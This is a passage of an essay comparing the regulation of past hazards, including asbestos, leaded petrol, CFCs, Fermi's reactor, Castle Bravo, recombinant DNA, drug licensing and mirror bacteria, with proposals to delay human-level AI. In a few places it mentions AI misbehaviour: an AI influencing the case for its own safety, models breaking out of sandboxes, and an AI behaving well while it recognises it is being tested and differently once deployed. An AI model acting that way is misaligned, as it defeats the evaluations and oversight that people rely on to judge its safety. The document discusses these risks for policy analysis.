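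Deciding who counts as an expert is harder for AI risk than for reactor safety. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had tended to see the risk differently. She would therefore choose people who have studied such risks. Critics could object that people who study catastrophe are usually the ones who already fear it, but many ordinary machine-learning researchers may never have examined the question. Whoever chose the board could therefore largely determine its verdict.

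How the experts' judgments are combined matters as well. Suppose 99 experts out of 100 think a system carries no risk, and one thinks it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. A supermajority vote would approve it. But the average of their estimates is 1 in 1,000, ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000. A strict numerical limit on the average estimate can therefore let a few worried experts block a system, while in a vote they can be outvoted even if they are right.

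The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for broad scientific consensus without saying how anyone would recognise it. A usable rule would name the panel, the question and the required majority before a developer presented its case. To make agreement more trustworthy, Ord and colleagues suggest that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. Agreement means less if everyone relied on the same tests or the same theory, because they could all share the same mistake. Separately written programs, for example, often fail on the same inputs.

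Judges also have to understand what they approve. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI can now write a safety case that looks coherent even if nobody involved understands it, and that an AI system might influence the case for its own safety. They designed tests that ask decision-makers to explain the argument in their own words, predict how new evidence would change it, and list what they did not understand. They had not yet tried these tests on anyone.

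Even a perfectly informed panel could say only how large the risk was, not whether it was tolerable. HSE held that the people who have to bear a risk should decide that, with the best technical advice available. It published its limits, invited comments and printed them all, and a public inquiry then examined the document. Readers could compare the risks from a reactor and from driving because HSE gave them a figure for each. Experts disagree about the risk from human-level AI, so readers would first have to decide whose figure to believe.

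## Technologies used before their risks were understood

If experts cannot agree on the risk from human-level AI, people can at least study how earlier dangers came to light. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contains 14 histories of hazards such as asbestos, radiation and mad cow disease. The agency, which supplies information to European governments, chose well-known hazards that people by then understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. It asked for each history to cover when the first credible warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were, and what later decision-makers can learn.

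The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) adds older hazards such as leaded petrol and tobacco smoke, newer technologies such as mobile phones and nanotechnology, and a study of false alarms.

Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, so they knew their subjects very well but were not neutral. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on ozone, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the chapter on asbestos, had helped set up the first register of a cancer that asbestos causes.

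*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's first volume, advises governments to expect surprises, monitor health and the environment for decades, look for blind spots in the science, compare a technology with its alternatives, and keep regulators independent of the industry. It also advises them to act on "reasonable grounds for concern" instead of studying a problem indefinitely. None of the twelve lessons requires a developer to prove that something is safe before using it, and the chapter rejects blanket opposition to innovation.

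### Asbestos

Asbestos is a mineral whose fibres resist heat. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg date the first warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs.

A year later, a 33-year-old man told a London doctor that ten people had been working in his part of the factory when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. The doctor described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now doing more to control dust. Nobody checked the man's account of the other deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

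In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers who had spent at least 20 years in the asbestos industry. Britain introduced dust rules the next year, but the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

Meanwhile, researchers found that asbestos was more dangerous than Deane had known. In 1955 Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. By 1960 doctors in South Africa had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a fatal cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Of 47 patients, 45 had been in contact with asbestos, some only by playing on waste dumps as children. A few months of contact seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years to appear.

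Britain and the European Union adopted full bans on asbestos in 1998 and 1999. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that past use would still cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in Europe over the following 35 years. A study for Greenpeace estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected.

Gee and Greenberg call one reason for the delay the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories kept reducing their dust during that time. Workers who fell ill had therefore been exposed to earlier, dustier conditions, and managers could argue that current conditions were safe. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years or more, by which time conditions had changed again.

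### Leaded petrol

Physicians had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped fuel from igniting too early in an engine. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923 and 1924, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

The first warning about leaded petrol came in 1922, before it went on sale, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the head of the service then asked General Motors whether it had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, its chief chemist, replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", but admitted that it had no experimental data. He still expected the average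 street to have too little lead to detect.

In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol. General Motors had paid the Bureau of Mines, a government agency, to test the lead additive on animals, on terms that let the company selling the additive comment on and approve drafts. The bureau reported no danger to the public. Other scientists objected that it had used too few animals for too short a time.

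Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought nobody should introduce leaded petrol for general use until there was "absolute proof" that it would not endanger the public. Today's advocates of waiting make almost the same demand about human-level AI. At a conference in 1925, Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

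Henderson was right. For several decades, the industry and scientists it paid did most of the research. Independent scientists did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people's bodies contained hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. At the peak in the mid-1970s, leaded petrol released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, it was off the US market by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000. Needleman (1998) notes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about 60 to deal with the problem.

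The harm from leaded petrol is harder to count than deaths from asbestos. Lead reduces children's mental ability and attention span, even in amounts that experts once considered safe, and the damage is mostly permanent. Giving up leaded petrol in 1925 would probably have cost drivers little, because an alcohol additive worked equally well and experts considered it cleaner.

### CFCs

Midgley also led the General Motors team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for industry in the 1930s. These gases seemed much safer than earlier refrigerants, which could catch fire or poison people if they leaked. CFCs were not flammable or toxic, and they did not react with other chemicals. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans too. Annual production of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

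Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, describes how scientists discovered the danger of CFCs. In 1971 James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica with a very sensitive detector and found CFCs in the air all the way. He was using them to trace the movement of air between the hemispheres, and nobody thought they were harmful. But his results showed that almost nothing was removing them from the atmosphere.

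The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland wondered where the gases would end up. They concluded that CFCs slowly drift up to the stratosphere, about 15 to 50 kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine destroys a molecule of ozone, the gas that shields life from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The second reaction releases the chlorine, so a single atom can keep destroying ozone for years.

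Molina and Rowland predicted in 1974 that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in nonessential spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Farman's team reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Scientists did not confirm a worldwide loss of ozone until 1988. Schummer thinks the discovery of the hole influenced the agreement, but The Open University notes that some negotiators thought it played little part.

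The prediction was wrong in some details. Molina and Rowland expected faster losses worldwide than scientists later measured, and they did not foresee the Antarctic hole, where up to half the ozone disappears each spring. They had left out reactions on the surface of particles because nobody knew enough about them, and those reactions turned out to cause the hole. A NASA satellite had recorded low ozone readings there for several years, but its operators seem to have taken them for errors.

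Slides from CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cite a United Nations estimate that acting from 1987 prevented about 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. But Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought an end to the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

| | Asbestos | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1879 | 1923 | 1930s |
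| First credible warning | 1898 | 1922 | 1974 |
| Decisive action | 1998–99 (British and EU bans) | 1986 (off the US market), 2000 (banned in Europe) | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) |
| Time from warning to decisive action | About 100 years | 64 to 78 years | 13 years |
| Estimated harm | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in Europe over 35 years | Lasting damage to children's mental ability, with no simple total | About 2% of ozone lost per decade over northern mid-latitudes, 1970–91, and more over Antarctica |

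### What people could have known

Of the three cases, only CFCs support the claim that nobody can foresee what a technology will do, though people often cite all three as evidence for it. The dangers of leaded petrol were foreseeable before anyone sold it, and by 1930 the British government had clear evidence that asbestos was disabling workers. In both cases, governments and companies failed to act on what they knew, so better ways of predicting harm would not have helped much.

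Asbestos is a slightly mixed case. Deane's warning came 19 years after mining began, and nobody knew about mesothelioma until much later. But strict dust control in 1898 or 1931 would have reduced the cancers too, even if its supporters had only meant to prevent lung scarring.

The European Environment Agency's editors distinguish uncertainty, where people know a harm is possible but not how likely it is, from ignorance, where nobody has thought of the harm. Until 1974, nobody had thought that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, and chemists had no reason to test a refrigerant for effects many kilometres overhead.

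Even so, Molina and Rowland discovered the danger of CFCs by reasoning, before anyone could identify a victim. The work took them about four months, mostly in the library, because other scientists had already published all the data they needed. They probably could not have done it in the 1930s, since much of the research on the stratosphere was recent. Their work also depended partly on use of the gases, because Lovelock could measure how CFCs accumulated only after factories had released them.

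The agency's editors argue that CFCs carried warning signs from the start, because they were new, lasted a very long time and would spread everywhere. This is partly hindsight, because the stability that let CFCs reach the stratosphere also made them safe in a kitchen. A rule against every new and long-lasting chemical would have stopped CFCs, but it would also have left people with dangerous refrigerators for longer and might have blocked other, harmless chemicals.

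A rule of "not before it is shown to be safe" would have had a different effect in each case. It would have stopped leaded petrol, because General Motors had no data, and even a modest demand for independent experiments would have delayed the product. Asbestos would have required a very long wait, because a trial on workers could have missed mesothelioma for 40 years. CFCs would probably have passed, because their makers could have presented an excellent safety case in 1935, with good evidence about fire and poisoning, and the experts judging it would not have known to ask about ozone.

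### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

All 14 cases in the first volume are false negatives, meaning real hazards that people failed to act on. The agency also wanted examples of false positives, where governments restricted something that proved harmless. It invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none that it considered suitable.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched more thoroughly. Two of them retold the study for the agency's second volume. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, explain that they collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms or overregulation. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions:

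1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk.

Their list of verdicts gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
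| People raised an alarm, but regulators did not act | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine cases were these:

- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to cause severe losses again. The losses were much smaller.
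- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the US government began to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin.** From 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on this sweetener, which causes bladder cancer in rats but, by general scientific agreement, not in people.
- **Food irradiation.** US regulators were slow to allow the use of radiation to kill germs in food, although reviews found the food safe to eat.

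The swine flu case shows that a precaution can itself cause deaths. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme. By then, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the committee never properly discussed this.

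Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong at the time. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. A precaution can be judged a false positive only in hindsight, and it may still have been reasonable, just as buying insurance can be sensible even if it is never needed.

### Cox's criticism

*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), published in the same journal as the original study, argued that the study's criteria were biased towards finding real risks. Cox approved of the attempt to check the record, but thought the team had called many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm. For example, the team had treated a statistical link between a product and a disease as proof that one caused the other, regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and the lack of a known safe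 dose as evidence of danger. He wrote that such criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

Cox has a good point about the standard of evidence. To count as a false positive, a case needed at least 67% confidence that there was no harm, but the published criterion for a real risk required only a hazard and some exposure to it. By that standard, almost any toxic substance counts as a real risk, however small the dose. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

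However, moving a case from "real" to "uncertain" does not make it a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner are right that the critics' lists were unreliable. The 88 supposed false alarms included the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. Several, including acid rain, came from Wildavsky, who argued for learning by trial and error.

The figure of four in 88, about 5%, is therefore much less precise than it looks. Of the 32 cases in which the team decided whether the risk was real, four, or one in eight, were false positives. If all the uncertain cases were also false positives, the total would be 36 in 88, or 41%. If Cox is right about the "real" cases, the share could be even higher.

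The definition also leaves out some of the costs that worry opponents of precaution. It does not count a government's great overreaction to a small but real risk, or a fall in vaccination caused by public fear if regulators did not act. A useful product that nobody developed because of strict rules would not appear on any list. Hansen and Tickner reply that regulation can encourage innovation; the warning on saccharin, for example, may have helped other sweeteners. But four cases are little evidence for a general rule.

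The study concludes that fear of false positives should not prevent justified precaution, partly because false positives are rare compared with false negatives. It cannot support that comparison, because it examined cases that critics had complained about, not a representative sample of regulations, and did not count false negatives. Two of the four false positives were a vaccination campaign and a planting policy, not restrictions on a technology.

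Counting cases also ignores how much harm each mistake does, so a warning label on a sweetener gets the same weight as a decades-long ban on human-level AI. Delaying food irradiation did consumers little harm because there were other ways to keep food clean. The harm from wrongly banning human-level AI would similarly depend on how much people could achieve with more limited systems.

### Histories chosen because they ended badly

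The agency's histories have a similar problem. The editors chose hazards that had become well known, so readers cannot use the histories to estimate how often new technologies cause serious harm. A book about twenty disasters would be equally alarming whether people had introduced 50 new technologies or 50,000.

The same problem affects the histories' evidence about warnings. Someone who searches the archives after a disaster will often find an early warning, because almost every technology has critics. To judge how seriously to take a new warning, people also need to know how often critics warn about technologies that turn out to be harmless.

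Suppose 5% of new technologies cause serious harm, and 90% of those prompt an early warning. These figures and the ones below are only illustrative.

| Share of harmless technologies that also attract a warning | Chance that a technology with a warning is harmful |
|---|---|
| 2% | 70% |
| 30% | 14% |

The agency's records would be the same in both cases. Nobody has the figure for the first column, which would depend heavily on what counts as a credible warning. But even a 14% chance could justify delay if the possible harm were great enough and waiting had few drawbacks.

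The histories are much better evidence about how institutions behave after a good warning. Even there, the choice of cases exaggerates the problem, because there may be no disaster to write about when a government acts early and prevents the harm.

### Warnings about AI

Researchers described how people might lose control of superintelligence years before companies set out to build it, whereas the damage from CFCs was unimaginable before 1974. But AI may also cause harms that nobody has foreseen.

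Deane had seen workers made sick by asbestos, and Clark knew that lead was a poison, but the warnings about AI describe a harm that nobody has observed. Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs is a closer match, because nobody had observed that harm either. But each step in their argument was a claim about chemistry, and other scientists soon found CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, as the two had predicted. Researchers can also test some of the claims about AI, such as whether models break out of a sandbox, but they cannot yet test whether a superintelligence would overpower people. Governments could cite CFCs as a precedent for acting before harm appears, but the evidence that CFCs would cause harm was much stronger than the evidence about AI is now.

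The first American restriction on CFCs was also narrow. It covered nonessential spray cans, which manufacturers could already replace with pump sprays, but not refrigerators. A ban on human-level AI would affect a product with no obvious substitute.

Asbestos and lead are a more serious warning for people who want to develop AI and the methods for controlling it together, because their plan depends on companies and governments responding quickly when something goes wrong. After Deane's report, Britain took 33 years to introduce asbestos rules, and then hardly enforced them. The lead industry paid for most of the research into its own product. Similarly, AI companies still run many of the most important tests on their own models.

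AI developers could also repeat the asbestos manufacturers' argument that conditions had improved. After each incident, a company can say that its next model is safer, then replace that model too before outsiders have finished studying it. AI models change faster than conditions in the asbestos industry did, but they can also be studied faster. Researchers can often test a model within days, whereas asbestos researchers had to wait decades to see who fell ill.

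From 1974, the American manufacturer DuPont said repeatedly that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful, a policy that resembles AI companies' promises to pause. Schummer believes the dispute over what counted as credible evidence was a way to gain time. A promise to stop is much harder to evade if the company says beforehand what evidence would make it stop and lets someone else judge whether that evidence exists.

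None of these cases tests the claim that people will have only one chance to get superintelligence right. Asbestos, lead and CFCs did their damage slowly, and people kept the power to stop using them, so governments could act decades late and still prevent many deaths.

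## Cases where control came before use

Companies sold asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs before people had learned to limit the harm. In a few other cases, people tried to control something dangerous before using it, or even before making it.

### The first nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists describe the reaction by its multiplication factor, *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

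In a pile of uranium and graphite, a neutron generation lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. If fission released every neutron at once, a reaction with a *k* of only 1.0006 would double in just over a second and grow by a factor of about four million billion in a minute.

Fortunately, some neutrons come out late. In May 1942, seven months before the first reactor ran, three physicists reported how many. They bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons, switched off the source, and counted the neutrons that kept emerging. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official US history of the bomb project, about 1% came out at least a hundredth of a second late, and a few as much as a minute late.

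That 1% of late neutrons makes control possible. With *k* at 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone give 1.0006 × 0.99, or about 0.991. Because this is below 1, the reaction cannot grow until the late neutrons arrive. Later measurements put the late share nearer 0.65%, but the argument still holds. The protection disappears if *k* rises far enough for the prompt neutrons to sustain the reaction by themselves.

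Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, from layers of graphite bricks and lumps of uranium. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, described how they measured their approach to the critical size, at which *k* reaches 1. Uranium gives off a few neutrons naturally. Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. This activity, *A*, would become infinite at the critical size, so they instead plotted *R*²/*A*, which would fall to zero there, where *R* is the pile's effective radius.

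| Layers built | *A* (counts per minute) | *R*²/*A* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches zero at about layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical point. Well before that layer, the team had inserted strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and any one strip could stop the reaction. They stopped building at layer 57. On 2 December 1942 they withdrew the cadmium and let the power rise to about half a watt, at which point an automatic device pulled in the safety rods. With all the cadmium out, the reaction doubled about once a minute.

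The physicists made one mistake in the dangerous direction when they estimated *k* from smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. Fermi concluded that these estimates were probably 0.003 or 0.004 too low, which is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the critical value. According to the history at Atomic Archive, the pile became critical at only three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for. The error did no harm because the team was also measuring the real pile as it grew.

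Both sides of the argument about AI can therefore cite this case. Fermi's team understood the danger and had a tested way to stop the reaction before they started it, which is what advocates of waiting would want. But the team got its best evidence from the half-built reactor, which supports the other side.

Larger reactors still surprised their builders. In 1944 the first big plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, shut itself down soon after starting because xenon, a product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. The Chicago pile had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect. In 1986, more than 40 years after physicists had learned to control a reactor, operators at Chernobyl lost control of one within seconds.

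### Burning the atmosphere, and Castle Bravo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that made more of them fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Nobody could test this safely on a small scale, because a test that started this chain reaction would have burned the whole atmosphere.

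Physicists calculated the balance of energy instead. Very hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the air loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report. Where they were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused practically every time they collided with enough energy.

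Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The narrowest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at more than a hundred billion degrees. A bomb would have had to use up about 1,500 kilograms of nuclear material with perfect efficiency to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the first bomb used up about one kilogram. The three physicists still wanted more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

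Their report came a year after the first test. But according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled in 1991 that physicists had ruled out the danger before the test. Fermi was joking when he took bets on it.

The calculation was right, but bomb designers got another one badly wrong eight years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, almost double their maximum.

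Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the fuel, lithium deuteride. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. In the explosion, however, fast neutrons split it too:

⁷Li + n → ³H + ⁴He + n

The reaction produced extra tritium and released a neutron, causing much more fuel to burn. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

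Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted an upper limit. They assumed that the nitrogen reacted about as fast as it could, so a mistake about the true rate would hardly have mattered. Bravo's designers instead wanted a best estimate, which was badly wrong because they overlooked one reaction. Even their stated range was too narrow, because it allowed only for the uncertainties they knew about.

Showing in advance that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe would require an argument of the first kind. Physicists could make one because energy limits what a fire can do. Researchers know of no comparable quantity that limits what a human-level AI could do once it had access to the world.

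### Recombinant DNA

Biologists in the early 1970s had much less theory to work with. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The scientists had no evidence that either had harmed anyone. The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows researchers kept to it.

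About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules that set four levels of laboratory containment, from an ordinary bench to sealed rooms with airlocks. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria. One strain needed nutrients it could not get in the human gut, so it would die if somebody swallowed it.

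Containment let scientists test the dangers they feared. NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH loosened its rules that year and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

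James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later came to think the alarm had been a mistake. But biologists could not have known that in 1974, and the full moratorium lasted only about seven months. It was also narrow, and people could end it without proving that the technology was safe in general. A wait for human-level AI might be far longer, and there would be no sealed laboratory in which to settle whether it is safe.

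The restraint did not extend to secret weapons work. During the same years, the Soviet Union was building a programme to develop biological weapons with the new methods, and an agreement among scientists who published their work could not stop it.

### Licensing new drugs

Drug licensing is probably the most familiar rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer. In 1937 a Tennessee company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company tested the mixture's flavour but not its safety, and no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The following year Congress required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a drug's safety before selling it.

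Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In September 1960 the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. At first she was worried about reports of nerve damage in patients. By the end of 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed at least 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the company had given doctors samples for loosely controlled trials.

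Kelsey was right to refuse to approve thalidomide, though she did not foresee the birth defects. Companies did not routinely test drugs on pregnant animals, and common laboratory rats are unusually resistant to this effect of the drug. Americans escaped most of the harm because she insisted on better evidence, and while she waited for it, the danger became known from birth defects in other countries.

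Congress tightened the law in 1962. Companies now had to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval. The FDA also gained more control over trials on people. A company now typically goes through these stages:

| Stage | Who takes the drug |
|---|---|
| Laboratory work | Cells and animals |
| Phase 1 | Usually 20 to 100 people, starting with low doses |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients |
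| Phase 3 | Several hundred to a few thousand patients |
| After approval | The public, while doctors report side effects |

Companies make a drug before proving it safe. They give small doses to a few people, then test it on more people as evidence accumulates. Tegmark's comparison of AI regulation with drug licensing therefore supports a check before release much better than a check before pretraining.

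The evidence from drug trials is also limited, because even a trial of 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000. The painkiller Vioxx passed its trials and went on sale in 1999, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Strict licensing can also harm patients by delaying or preventing useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries.

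Staged trials work because a drug's effects are mostly confined to the people who take it. Doctors can start with a tiny dose and stop the trial if something goes wrong. Some researchers fear that an AI system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well until it is deployed, which a drug can't do.

### Mirror bacteria

The closest parallel to the proposal about AI is a recent warning about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

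In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one. They included some who had regarded making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most of the group had at first doubted that there was a serious risk. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, explained the danger step by step:

1. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss much of a mirror infection.
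2. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them.
3. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form.
4. They might therefore spread through many environments and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

Scientists have tested parts of this argument and found, for example, that mirror proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. The rest is inference, and the group admitted that its analysis was uncertain. Experts had missed the problem before. In a 2010 interview, the geneticist George Church, one of the 38, initially said that mirror germs could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*.

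The group rejected the solution that had worked after Asilomar. Scientists could make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, or somebody might make a mistake. Once such a bacterium existed, another laboratory could also remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics could protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean with them.

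Adamala and colleagues think nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They would also stop work on key steps such as building a complete mirror genome. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting medicines, and on how those molecules affect the immune system. The immune research would let scientists look for reassuring evidence without making a mirror organism.

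Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to make mirror organisms, though the European Union, the United States and China funded such projects in the past, some as recently as 2019. At a 2025 meeting held 50 years after Asilomar, no one argued that the benefits of mirror life outweighed the risks, according to slides published by the National Academies. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, according to the encyclopedia article *Mirror-image life*.

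Governments have done less. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. The policy does not prohibit privately funded work, and it states that a complete stop would need new legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy as a whole would make it harder to fight infectious disease. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, no government had banned mirror-life research by law by September, and scientists disagreed about whether governments should do so yet.

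An international group is drafting recommendations for preventing mirror life. Its four leaders include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

It is too early to count this as a success. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so nobody has yet had to give up something they could build. The parts are also becoming easier to make. Laboratories have built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*.

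### Which conditions human-level AI meets

Five conditions help to explain how people could keep control in these cases, though none of the cases clearly met them all.

| Case | Working theory | Safe small-scale tests | Physical containment | Few actors | Reversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago reactor | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly, since the damage would have been local |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
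| Castle Bravo | Incomplete | Partly | No | Yes | Not for the people exposed |
| Recombinant DNA | Very little | Yes | Yes | Fairly few at first | Unknown in 1974 |
| New drugs | Partly | Yes | Mostly, through control of doses | No, but regulators control sales | For society, though not for every patient |
| Mirror bacteria | Partly | Only on separate molecules | Not reliable | Yes, so far | Probably not |
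| Human-level AI | No | Disputed | Disputed | Fairly few at the frontier | Disputed |

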